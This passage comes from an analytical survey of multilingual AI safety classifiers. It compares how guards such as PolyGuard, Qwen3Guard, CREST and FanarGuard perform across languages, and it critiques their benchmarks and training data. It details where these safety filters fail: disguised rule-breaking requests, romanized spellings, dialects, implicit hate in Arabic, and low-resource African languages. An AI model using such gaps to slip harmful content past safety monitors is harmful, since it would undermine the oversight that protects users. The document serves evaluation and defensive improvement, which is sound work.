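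WildGuard was trained on an English dataset that was later translated to train PolyGuard. WildGuard's English training carried over well to French but poorly to Arabic. PolyGuard scored 33 points higher than WildGuard in Arabic, almost as high as in English. The two guards are built on different language models, so the translations may not explain all the gain. Still, only about 18% of the answers in this benchmark are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 31. The high Arabic scores must therefore reflect some ability to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

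Results on other tests are less even. On XSafety, a set of unsafe prompts in ten languages, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 72 in English to 35 in the other languages. All 11 classifiers in that comparison did worse outside English, so problems with the translations or labels may partly explain the drop.

Qwen3Guard also seems less likely to label toxic language "unsafe" in Arabic than in English. It has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", which operators can count as either. On the toxic requests in RTP-LX, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic when "controversial" counted as unsafe, but 74.8 and 43.5 when it counted as safe. An operator who chose the more permissive setting after testing it only in English would lose far more protection in Arabic than in English.

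### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages without translating the training data into all of them. They first translated a small set of harmful prompts into each language and ran the translations through XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages. They then averaged the results into one vector per language and used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups.

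The researchers then picked one or two major languages from each group, 13 in total, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They translated about 30,000 English training examples into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned the encoder on the combined data.

The larger version of CREST, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across eleven languages that were not in its safety training. In a separate experiment, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. In Assamese, training on the language itself improved the score by less than a point. If these scores reflected real use, labelled data in Sindhi or Assamese would hardly be worth collecting.

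The tests don't measure false alarms well. Three of the six (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of its prompts are harmless, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. CREST scored 78.1 on it in English, 73.7 on average in the eleven unseen languages, and only 68.6 in Thai. Outside English, CREST therefore lost much of its advantage over flagging everything.

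The language groups may also matter less than the design suggests. On East and Southeast Asian languages, a classifier trained on Hindi scored 85.1, almost as high as one trained on Chinese (85.8). The gap was larger on Indian languages, where the classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and the one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. Such small differences could mean that XLM-RoBERTa's shared representation is very broad, or that the tests are easy.

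All the non-English versions of these six tests are machine translations. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this limit and point to weaker results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset collected without translation, where the larger CREST model scored only 56.8. This result suggests that CREST has trouble with unfamiliar cultural content. It probably doesn't reflect a failure to transfer between languages, because the dataset appears to be in English, and WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 67.4 on it.

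### Translating first, or reading the model's internal state

X-Guard, which Upadhayay and Behzadan presented in 2025, translates the input before classifying it. This avoids the need for a boundary that works in every language, but the translation must keep whatever made the text harmful. Suppose an English classifier catches 90% of harmful texts when the translation is good and 20% when the translation loses the harmful meaning. If 80% of the translations are good,

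recall = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76.

The translator adds 14 percentage points to the miss rate. Errors are most likely on slang and dialect words such as the Moroccan *ʿafiya* ("fire"). Bansal and Mishra criticize X-Guard for relying on inaccurate translations, but their own training data and main tests are also machine-translated.

Translation is also awkward for a classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The meaning of a sentence may depend on its last word, so the translator has to wait or keep revising its output.

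OmniGuard avoids translation by training a small classifier on a language model's internal representations. The language model computes these anyway, so the classifier adds little computation, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. If the model represents a Twi request poorly, or represents its harmfulness along a different direction from English, the classifier has no useful input.

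### HateCheck in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published the eleven-language hate speech experiment mentioned earlier, which tests transfer across languages. It uses HateCheck, an English test suite, and its extension to ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test sentences, which are grouped by what each one does. For example, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, although both contain the word "queer".

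The researchers used 138 to 145 hateful cases per language, all of them implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. A constructed example is "This town was lovely until those people came." They also used 882 to 973 harmless cases per language that resemble hate, such as neutral mentions of a minority and statements that deny a hateful claim or quote one to condemn it. A constructed example is "Nobody should say that immigrants ruin a town."

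The researchers tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The table shows how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless cases (AUC). The keyword list and the native speakers give only yes-or-no verdicts, so the table shows their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases they got right. For such verdicts, this equals AUC.

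| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
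| Mandarin | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Hindi (romanized) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The average AUC in the first nine languages was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanized Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard also averaged 0.81 in the nine languages, but it scored the same 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanized Hindi even though its developers had trained it on both Arabic and Hindi.

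The amount of safety training data doesn't explain this pattern. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's data, more than German, French or Spanish, yet the boundary didn't carry over to Arabic. It did carry over to Dutch, where the larger Qwen3Guard did as well as in English. Dutch is not among the 13 languages listed separately in the training data, and all the unlisted languages together make up only 5.6%, so there was little or no Dutch safety data. Dutch's close relation to English may help, but Mandarin isn't closely related to English and still reached 0.80.

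The error rates show what changed with size.

| Guard | Error | Nine other languages | Arabic | Romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Harmless cases flagged | 40–50% | 43% | 23% |
| | Implicit hate missed | 15–42% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless cases flagged | 23–31% | 29% | 20% |
| | Implicit hate missed | 9–24% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | Harmless cases flagged | 59–65% | 69% | 57% |
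| | Implicit hate missed | 1–6% | 16% | 40% |

In the nine languages, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless cases and missed less hate. In Arabic it flagged fewer harmless cases but missed more hate, so most of the change there amounts to a higher threshold for flagging. PolyGuard had its highest false-positive rate and its second-highest miss rate in Arabic. All three guards had their lowest false-positive rates in romanized Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so false-positive rates alone would give operators a misleading picture of how well the guards work.

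Native speakers separated the Arabic and Hindi cases well, so the cases are readable. The toxicity classifier beat every guard on romanized Hindi, though its AUC of 0.64 is poor. Script may explain much of the Hindi result. PolyGuard's translated Hindi was presumably in the standard Devanagari script, and the guard missed severe prompts far more often in romanized Bengali than in Bengali script. But the Arabic cases were in Arabic script, so the Arabic result needs another explanation.

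### How much the HateCheck result shows

Detecting implicit hate is outside these guards' main task, and Sabadin and colleagues gave them each sentence as a user's request, paired with an empty answer for PolyGuard. The AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how well the guards detect harmful instructions. But the mismatch was the same in Dutch and Arabic, so it can't by itself explain why the guards did so much better in Dutch.

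The test cases could explain part of the gap. Multilingual HateCheck covers the same kinds of sentence in each language, but the sentences are not translations of each other, so the Arabic ones may be harder for a model. The implicit hate cases in each language are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only about 20 templates. Translating the Arabic cases into English and running the guards again would help show whether the cases are the problem. If the AUC rose to about 0.8, the problem would be the guards' handling of Arabic, but if it stayed near 0.6, it would more likely be the cases.

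The comparison with native speakers is uneven as well. The English suite includes only cases on which most annotators agreed with the intended label, which raises the human score. In French, annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful, so the guards matched a low standard.

The researchers have ties to a safety vendor, so they have an interest in the result. But they did not test the vendor's own product, and they released their code and the output for every case, which lets others check the figures.

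### BabelSafe and regulatory rules

The benchmark *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) avoids translation in another way. It is based on 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. Language models extracted rules from each document and wrote requests that broke or respected those rules, all in the document's original language. The benchmark covers 13 language settings, including Arabic and two versions of French.

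Some requests break a rule directly, and others hide the same aim behind professional or bureaucratic wording. The table compares F1 scores on these with scores on the translated requests in PolyGuard's benchmark.

| Guard | Translated requests | BabelSafe, direct requests | BabelSafe, disguised requests | BabelSafe, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
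| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

These drops are weak evidence about language transfer because BabelSafe also uses different rules. Some forbid deploying a system without human oversight or hiding that AI produced a text. Few safety policies for chat assistants cover this, so a guard may have been following its own policy when it allowed these requests. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant rule with each BabelSafe text, which probably explains much of its lead.

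However, different rules can't fully explain why Qwen3Guard fell from 0.61 to 0.08, because the direct and disguised requests break the same rules. The guard seems to have relied heavily on blunt wording. It caught only 4% of the disguised violations across all the languages, so it probably did badly in English too.

Zhao and colleagues give scores by language only for their own guard, BabelGuard. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.64 on Arabic answers and 0.66 on English ones. On disguised requests, it scored 0.90 in Arabic and 0.92 in English. But its training data included BabelSafe requests in all 13 language settings, so these scores show that training in each language can give even results. They do not show that a boundary learned in English carries over to other languages. The texts are also less natural than HateCheck's, because language models wrote them.

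### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues examined the internals of open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to see whether safety training in English carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They gave the models harmful English questions translated into each language and corrected by native speakers, along with versions adapted to local culture.

For each language, they subtracted the average representation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. They called the English difference, *r*ₑ, the refusal direction. If *r*ₗ is the difference in another language, then

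retained component = (*r*ₑ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ).

If *r*ₑ is (10, 0) and *r*ₗ is (1, 5), the retained component is 10 / 100, or 10%. Harmful and harmless prompts still differ in the other language, but mostly along a direction that the English boundary does not depend on. A negative value means harmful prompts lie slightly on the harmless side.

The table shows the results for the translated prompts at a middle layer of three models.

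| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%. Adapting the prompts to local culture changed the figures by about three points at most, so the language mattered much more than the cultural details.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to their refusal mechanism. Part of their evidence is that the translated and adapted prompts had very similar representations within each language. But the two sets are versions of the same questions, and the calculation subtracts the same harmless average from both, so their representations should be similar even if the model barely understood the prompts.

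Native speakers found that the models often understood the languages poorly. Answers in Twi repeated themselves or copied the prompt, and some in Amharic were corrupted text, so poor understanding could explain much of the result for these two languages. The one clear example of the failure the researchers describe is a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request.

The internal measure also matches the models' behaviour poorly. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal to translated prompts was 3.6% in Hausa, where the retained component was near zero, but only 0.2% in Swahili. These figures count only set phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may miss other refusals, but they are a reason not to treat the retained component as a measure of safety.

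The study is relevant to OmniGuard's method because Oppong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of English prompts and applied them to the other languages. These classifiers often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. In Mistral, they gave harmful Swahili prompts a higher probability, even though the refusal directions didn't match. High scores on harmful prompts don't show that harmless Swahili prompts would score lower.

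CREST averaged an F1 of 83.9 in Hausa, which was not among its 13 training languages. This seems to contradict these findings, but CREST's developers trained it for safety in several languages, including Swahili, while the models in this study had no specific safety training in African languages. Half of the tests behind CREST's average also contain no harmless prompts. On JBB-Behaviors, it scored 71.5 in Hausa, less than five points above what it would have scored by flagging every prompt.

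### Why translated tests look better

A translated test mostly measures whether a classifier recognizes harms from English examples when they appear in another language. It keeps the topics, names and sentence patterns of the original and leaves out harms that people describe in local terms, such as *yaba* for methamphetamine pills in Bangladesh. Machine translation also tends to produce standard written language, so the test loses dialect and romanized spelling.

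Translated training data makes the problem worse because the classifier then learns from the same kind of text it is tested on. The three versions of PolyGuard that Kumar and colleagues trained show this effect.

| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's translated benchmark | F1 on other multilingual tests | Recall on a third group of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
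| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The version trained on translations scored 20 points higher on the translated benchmark than the one trained on real conversations, but no higher on the other tests. It also had more than three times as much training data. The benchmark and the translated training data come from the same English dataset and share its topics and labelling policy, so translation isn't the only reason for the 20-point gap. Still, an operator who saw only that benchmark would greatly overestimate the value of translated data.

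Translated tests can understate a classifier's miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful texts of the kind found in translated tests and 50% of those that use local terms or indirect wording. If the second kind makes up 30% of real harmful texts, the true miss rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, but a translated test would give 10%.

Translated tests can also make a classifier look worse than it is, since a bad translation may remove the harmful content from an example still labeled "unsafe". PolyGuard's high agreement between original and translated labels suggests this was rare in its data. It may be more common in languages that translation systems handle poorly.

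### Where the argument fails

The argument holds fairly well for explicit harm in languages the underlying model knows well. The Dutch HateCheck result suggests that transfer can work even for implicit hate, on text not translated from English.

In Arabic, the premise of a shared boundary is the more likely one to fail. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard handled translated Arabic answers almost as well as English ones, so they understand much of the language. Yet they could barely tell implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble it. A new threshold would not solve this, because the low AUC shows that the Arabic scores had not simply moved up or down together. What the guards learned about indirect hate in other languages seems not to apply in Arabic, although they may also have misunderstood some of the sentences.

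Carrying safety training over to another language relies on the model representing meaning similarly in both, which is doubtful for Twi, Amharic and romanized text. A classifier can't apply a safety boundary correctly to a sentence whose meaning the underlying model doesn't capture. More translated safety data may not help much unless the model is also trained on more ordinary text in that language or spelling.

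Arabic dialects probably lie between these cases. A model that knows standard Arabic will understand part of a Moroccan answer, but the boundary between safe and unsafe text has to carry over from English to standard Arabic and then to Moroccan. None of these studies tests the second step, so a guard's high score on translated Arabic is weak evidence of how it would handle an answer in dialect.

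## How classifiers for particular regions are built

Safety data translated from English leaves out local harms and everyday spelling, so some teams build classifiers for a single region. Fatehkia and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute developed FanarGuard, which scores answers in Arabic and English. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a small classifier for Singapore's mix of languages. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) covers eight languages of Southeast Asia with text that language models wrote. For India, *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model trained on translated data, and *UNITYAI-GUARD* (Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) presents a toxicity classifier.

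| Classifier | Languages | Source of the training text | Size | Romanized text | Judges answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard | Arabic, English | Public English safety data and model-written text, translated into Arabic | 468,000 request-answer pairs | None described | Yes |
| LionGuard 2 | English, Chinese, Malay, some Tamil | Mostly Singaporean forum comments | 26,207 texts | Romanized words in mixed sentences | Yes, but it learned mostly from comments |
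| SEA-Guard | Eight, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil | Language models | 870,000 samples per language | None described | Yes |
| IndicGuard | Ten Indian languages, English | An existing safety dataset, translated | 25,007 training examples per language | None described | Yes |
| UnityAI-Guard | Six Indian languages | Hate-speech datasets, news and web pages | 567,651 training texts | Some romanized Urdu, no separate score | No |

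### Write the policy

Fatehkia and colleagues started with answers that users of the Fanar chat service had marked as out of line with Arab norms. They sorted these into broad themes and expanded them into 27 topics, including polygamy, inheritance, halal food, apostasy and blasphemy laws. They included only points on which an Arab and a Western answer would differ sharply, and left out differences between Arab societies.

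Complaints are an inexpensive way to learn what users object to, but they are less likely to reveal harms that users have no reason to report, such as an answer that helps someone buy a drug under its local name.

Tan and colleagues work for Singapore's government technology agency and used a policy written for the country. The policy has six categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and misconduct. Four of these have two levels; for example, a discriminatory remark is level 1 and hate speech is level 2. The team advises other developers to settle the policy first, since every later choice depends on it.

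Beniwal and colleagues adopted the categories of Llama Guard 3 rather than defining their own. They still ran into local differences, since some North Indian family names can sound offensive to South Indian users and vice versa. This is one reason they trained a separate classifier for each language.

### Collect or write the text

The clearest evidence for using local text comes from Singapore. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on different data and compared average F1 scores.

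| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Public English safety datasets | 45.3 |
| Singaporean comments | 80.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

Most of their tests are also Singaporean, which favours the local comments, but the classifier has to handle Singaporean text. The final training set has 20,333 comments from forums and Reddit.

Comments don't look like requests to a chatbot, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them, which added 2,098 texts. In one example from the instructions, "your advice is garbage" becomes "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" The model had to keep the safety label, but the rewriting changes what the label means, since it was given to an insult and now applies to a request for help with one.

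FanarGuard needed pairs of requests and answers, which forums don't provide. For general safety, Fatehkia and colleagues collected public English datasets. For cultural norms, they had language models write 22,264 requests in two rounds. The first round used only the topic list, and the second used as examples the requests that had drawn the worst answers, to find harder cases.

Several models, some without safety training, then answered each request under an instruction to respect either Arab and Middle Eastern values or contemporary Western liberal values. This produced about 134,000 English pairs. The team added another 155,000 pairs from the safety data, choosing those whose answers seemed likely to depend on culture.

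The researchers translated all of this into Arabic with Google Translate. They avoided language models because these models often refuse to translate unsafe text. Three annotators rated more than 200 translated pairs, giving an average score of 4.49 out of 5. The worst error was translating "euthanasia" as "medical abortion". The translated text is presumably close to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), so FanarGuard's training data contained little dialect.

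In Singapore, translated training data made a classifier worse. When trained only on Singlish, the local mixed English, it had an F1 of 50.9 on a Tamil benchmark. Adding comments that GPT-4o mini had translated into Malay and Tamil lowered this to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini softened the abuse or missed the context. Slang-filled comments are probably harder to translate than the standard English translated for FanarGuard and PolyGuard, so this result doesn't mean that translated data is always harmful.

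Tasawong and colleagues used language models for nearly every step. One model wrote guidelines for a topic, such as food or festivals. Another wrote requests based on the guidelines, a language, and the country, age and sex of an imaginary author. Four models then answered the requests. The author's country matters because customs can differ between neighbouring countries. At the Songkran festival, for example, the ritual bathing of Buddha images comes at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand.

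The style of model-written safety data often reveals the label. For example, safe requests may be phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands. The team therefore trained a simple word-counting classifier and deleted the samples it could label with confidence. This cut the data from a million to 870,000 samples per language and left final performance about the same.

### Label it

Four language models rated the answers for FanarGuard on two scales from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural fit. The harmlessness label is the average rating, but the cultural label is the lowest, so a single model is enough to mark an answer as a breach of norms. For example, ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 2 would produce a label of 3.75 on the harmlessness scale but 2 on the cultural scale.

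The judges seemed to agree well, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.92 for safety and 0.85 for culture. The ICC measures how consistently raters score the same items, and 1 is perfect. But these figures describe the average of the whole panel, which is more stable than any one judge. If all four judges scored every answer, the reliability of one judge is

*R* / (4 − 3*R*),

where *R* is the panel's figure. This gives 0.74 for safety and 0.59 for culture. Since the cultural label is the lowest rating and not the average, the 0.85 says little about how reliable that label is.

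Most answers got high scores, so the team discarded many of them to balance the data. This left 468,000 pairs with safety labels, of which 374,000 were for training and the rest for validation and testing. The corresponding cultural set has 434,000 pairs.

Tan and colleagues also used language models as judges. They first had six people and six models label the same texts, then used a statistical test to find which models could best stand in for a human annotator. Only the best three labelled the full dataset. This check requires one small round of human labelling and can eliminate a poor judge before it affects thousands of labels.

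For SEA-Guard, a model judged each text ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). Suppose it chooses 0.5 four times, 0.75 five times and 1 once. The score is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.675,

which is just above the 0.66 needed for the label "harmful". Repeated runs show when the judge is unsure. They can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time.

UnityAI-Guard's training labels came partly from a list of toxic words, which made it practical to build a large dataset. Tamil has more training texts than Marathi (200,000 versus 38,171), but the largest model's F1 was lower in Tamil (78.6 versus 89.2). Much of the Tamil text came from news and general web pages, while the Marathi text came from existing datasets of offensive language. The tests also differ between the two languages, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

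None of these methods replaces keeping the separate votes of human annotators when a text is contested.

### Add the written forms people use

Regional projects have done the least about romanized text. IndicGuard's translated data is in native scripts, which fits its high miss rate on romanized Bengali in the BanglaShield tests. UnityAI-Guard's website can convert text typed in Latin letters into native script, but this doesn't help programs that send romanized text directly.

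LionGuard 2 is better prepared for mixed writing because the comments it was trained on include it, with romanized Chinese words such as *chio bu* ("pretty woman"). Tan and colleagues also tested it with random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. Its F1 on Singlish fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while the F1 of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. Random errors are a weak substitute for real spelling habits, though, because someone who writes 9 for an Arabic letter does so regularly.

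FanarGuard's developers could add Arabizi versions of their existing pairs without new labels, since training on all written forms worked best for Bengali.

### Choose a base model and train

LionGuard 2 sends each text to an OpenAI model that returns an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers representing the text's meaning. A small classifier with 0.85 million parameters turns these numbers into scores, so LionGuard 2 doesn't train a language model. A pilot test on Singlish compared this design with two heavier ones.

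| Design | F1, own test | F1, Singlish benchmark | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings and a small classifier | 82.9 | 85.8 | 1 minute on an ordinary processor |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on a large GPU |
| Fine-tuned open embedding model | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a small GPU |

The small classifier scores four points lower on the benchmark but is very cheap to train. However, its performance depends heavily on the embedding model. Across six models, F1 on the Singlish benchmark ranged from 44.6 to 88.1. The best one belongs to OpenAI, so if the company changes it, the Singapore team may have to retrain and retest the classifier.

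FanarGuard reads the request and answer together and produces the two scores directly. Training reduces the squared difference between these scores and the judges' labels. An operator can set a separate threshold for each score. Training on a single GPU took 15 hours for the smallest version, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, and 71 hours for the largest, with 4 billion.

On translated Arabic safety tests, the smallest version was almost as good as the largest, with an average F1 of 0.81 against 0.82. But its judgments of cultural fit were much further from human ratings than the largest version's. Recognizing explicit harm seems to require a less capable base model than judging cultural norms does.

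Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard on two small GPUs by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole 4-billion-parameter model. Adding culturally adapted data changed the guard's F1 from 0.820 to 0.821 on requests and from 0.785 to 0.784 on answers. This comparison doesn't support their conclusion that the data improved the guard.

### Test it with speakers

The table gives one main result for each project. The results can't be compared with each other because the projects used different tests and measures. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of test items that are harmful.

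| Classifier | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FanarGuard 4B | Five answer benchmarks, translated into Arabic | F1 0.82 | PolyGuard 0.83, Llama Guard 3 0.76 |
| LionGuard 2 | Singlish benchmark | F1 0.88 | Next best 0.70 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | Answers on cultural topics | AUPRC 0.74 | Qwen3Guard 0.73 |
| IndicGuard | Answers, own translated test | F1 0.88 | CultureGuard 0.83 |
| UnityAI-Guard (8B version) | Comments in six languages | F1 0.85 | Same model before fine-tuning 0.53 |

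FanarGuard's average of 0.82 across five benchmarks is good for a model half the size of PolyGuard, but two of the benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied its training data. On HarmBench, which supplied no training data, the 4B version scored 0.73 in Arabic, against 0.85 for PolyGuard and 0.81 for Llama Guard 3. All five benchmarks are machine translations, like the training data, so the average is weak evidence of how well FanarGuard classifies answers in dialect.

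#### FanarGuard against human raters

The test of cultural fit is more informative because people rated the answers and most of the questions came from real users. Fatehkia and colleagues collected 1,008 questions whose answers depend on culture and paired them with 1,448 answers, mostly from five language models. Three annotators, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, scored each answer from 1 to 5. About a quarter of the answers scored below 3.

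The researchers then compared each rater's scores with the average of the human scores. The figure for a single judge comes from *Fanar 2.0*.

| Rater | Average error | Average squared error | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, against the other two | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Judge models, average of four | 0.91 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| Best judge model (Qwen2.5, 72B) | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.52 |
| FanarGuard 0.4B | 0.97 | 1.74 | 0.39 |
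| FanarGuard 2B | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| FanarGuard 4B | 0.79 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that FanarGuard agrees with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. However, the comparison favours the filter, because it is compared with the average of three annotators' ratings, while each annotator is compared with the average of only two, which is noisier.

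A rough correction is possible if the annotators' errors are independent and equally large. If *v* is the average squared error of one annotator, the figure for one person against the average of two others is *v* + *v*/2 = 1.29, so *v* = 0.86. An equally good person compared with the average of three others would score *v* + *v*/3 = 1.15. FanarGuard's 1.12 is therefore only about as good as one more annotator.

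FanarGuard's ICC is also clearly lower than the annotators'. A filter can keep its average error small by giving moderate scores to everything, but its ICC falls if those scores don't rise and fall with people's. The best judge model came close to FanarGuard on all three measures, so FanarGuard's main advantage over that judge is that it has about one eighteenth as many parameters.

#### What speakers found elsewhere

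Native speakers in Singapore wrote 391 test cases designed to defeat LionGuard 2. LionGuard 2 beat the closest of five competitors by 2.4% in Chinese and 8.3% in Malay but performed only moderately in Tamil.

LionGuard 2 does much worse on answers. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, it had an AUPRC of 0.44 on answers about cultural topics, the lowest of any system they tested on answers. It also came last on the English answers, so language can't be the whole explanation. The test comes from a competing team and uses a different policy, but the result fits LionGuard 2's training data, which consists mostly of comments.

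SEA-Guard beat Qwen3Guard by only 1.5 points on those answers, and it did slightly worse on answers about general topics. Its lead was much larger on cultural requests in Southeast Asian languages, where it scored 0.62 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.48. Its cultural data seems to help more with recognizing risky requests than with judging a model's replies.

In its comparison on answers, IndicGuard reports the same score for CultureGuard on the combined test as on the test without jailbreak prompts in every language, which suggests a copying error. If CultureGuard's combined score mixes the parts in the same proportions as IndicGuard's, it would be about 0.85, and IndicGuard's lead would be three points instead of six.

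Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard flagged no safe prompts on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful ones for contrast. The published percentages fit a test with one safe prompt among 450, but the standard version has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the team used that version and mislabelled it, IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts, at least 63 of them safe, and its false-positive rate was at least 25% instead of zero.

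Beniwal and colleagues had two native speakers per language check all 30,000 test texts for UnityAI-Guard. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 in Punjabi to 0.99 in Hindi. A kappa of 0.99 is unusual for toxicity labels and may partly reflect the rule that any text with certain words counted as toxic.

### Put it to use and update it

*Fanar 2.0* describes the Qatari platform that uses the 4B version of FanarGuard. A coordinating program sends each request to a suitable model, such as the main language model, a translation system or one for Islamic questions. FanarGuard checks both the request and the output for safety and cultural fit. The developers also use feedback to improve their models through a partly automated process, so complaints can help them find gaps in the original topic list.

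LionGuard 2 runs on a Singapore government platform that lets public agencies add it to their own chat services. Training takes about a minute, so most of the work in adding a new slang term is finding and labelling examples. The team plans to monitor the classifier and retrain it as local needs change.

UnityAI-Guard has a public website with a feedback form, but received only a little over 200 requests after its launch in March 2025, nearly three quarters of them in Hindi. Voluntary feedback on that scale can't keep six classifiers up to date, especially in the languages with the least data.

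### The dispute over synthetic data

Synthetic data lets a small team cover subjects and languages that have no labelled text. SEA-Guard has about seven million samples across 53 cultural categories, far more than people could write and label by hand. Language models can also produce many harmful answers, which social media can't supply and few people would want to write.

One objection is that the language may be unnatural. Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers check 100 samples each. They rated 79.5% as good and 12.3% as awkward but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.2% were poor in both writing and labels, and most of these were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English. Only four of the 32 annotators checked Burmese, so roughly 30% or more of the Burmese samples must have been poor. The method was therefore least reliable for Burmese, where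 it was most needed, and Arabic dialects may have the same problem.

Another objection is that a classifier learns its judge's mistakes. FanarGuard provides some evidence of this. The 4B version's average error for cultural fit in Arabic was 0.40 points on test data labelled by the judges and 0.79 on test data rated by people. The judges also seem to agree with each other more than with people, since the reliability of one judge was about 0.59 within the panel, while the average intraclass correlation (ICC) between a judge and the human annotators was 0.38. Shared mistakes may explain only part of these gaps, because the two tests use different answers and a label based on a few human ratings is noisier than one from the panel. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have blind spots and that no person corrected the judges' labels.

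A larger panel of judges may not help if the models were trained on similar text. Four judges may all fail to recognize a local insult and so label it harmless. Checking the judges' labels against speakers' labels first, as in Singapore, addresses this problem if the speakers know the variety.

Synthetic data is most useful for covering missing topics and producing pairs of answers. It is a poor source of dialect and shouldn't be used for the test set. LionGuard 2 achieved its results with about 20,000 real comments, so even a modest collection of local text may be more useful than a very large generated one.

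### The dispute over cultural norms

One argument for cultural scores is that users may find an assistant disrespectful even when its answers are harmless by general standards. *Fanar 2.0* gives the example of a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum. In the FanarGuard benchmark, annotators gave scores below 3 to 30–37% of the answers from general-purpose models and to about 20% of those from two Arabic models. A filter without a cultural score still applies the norms of whoever wrote its policy.

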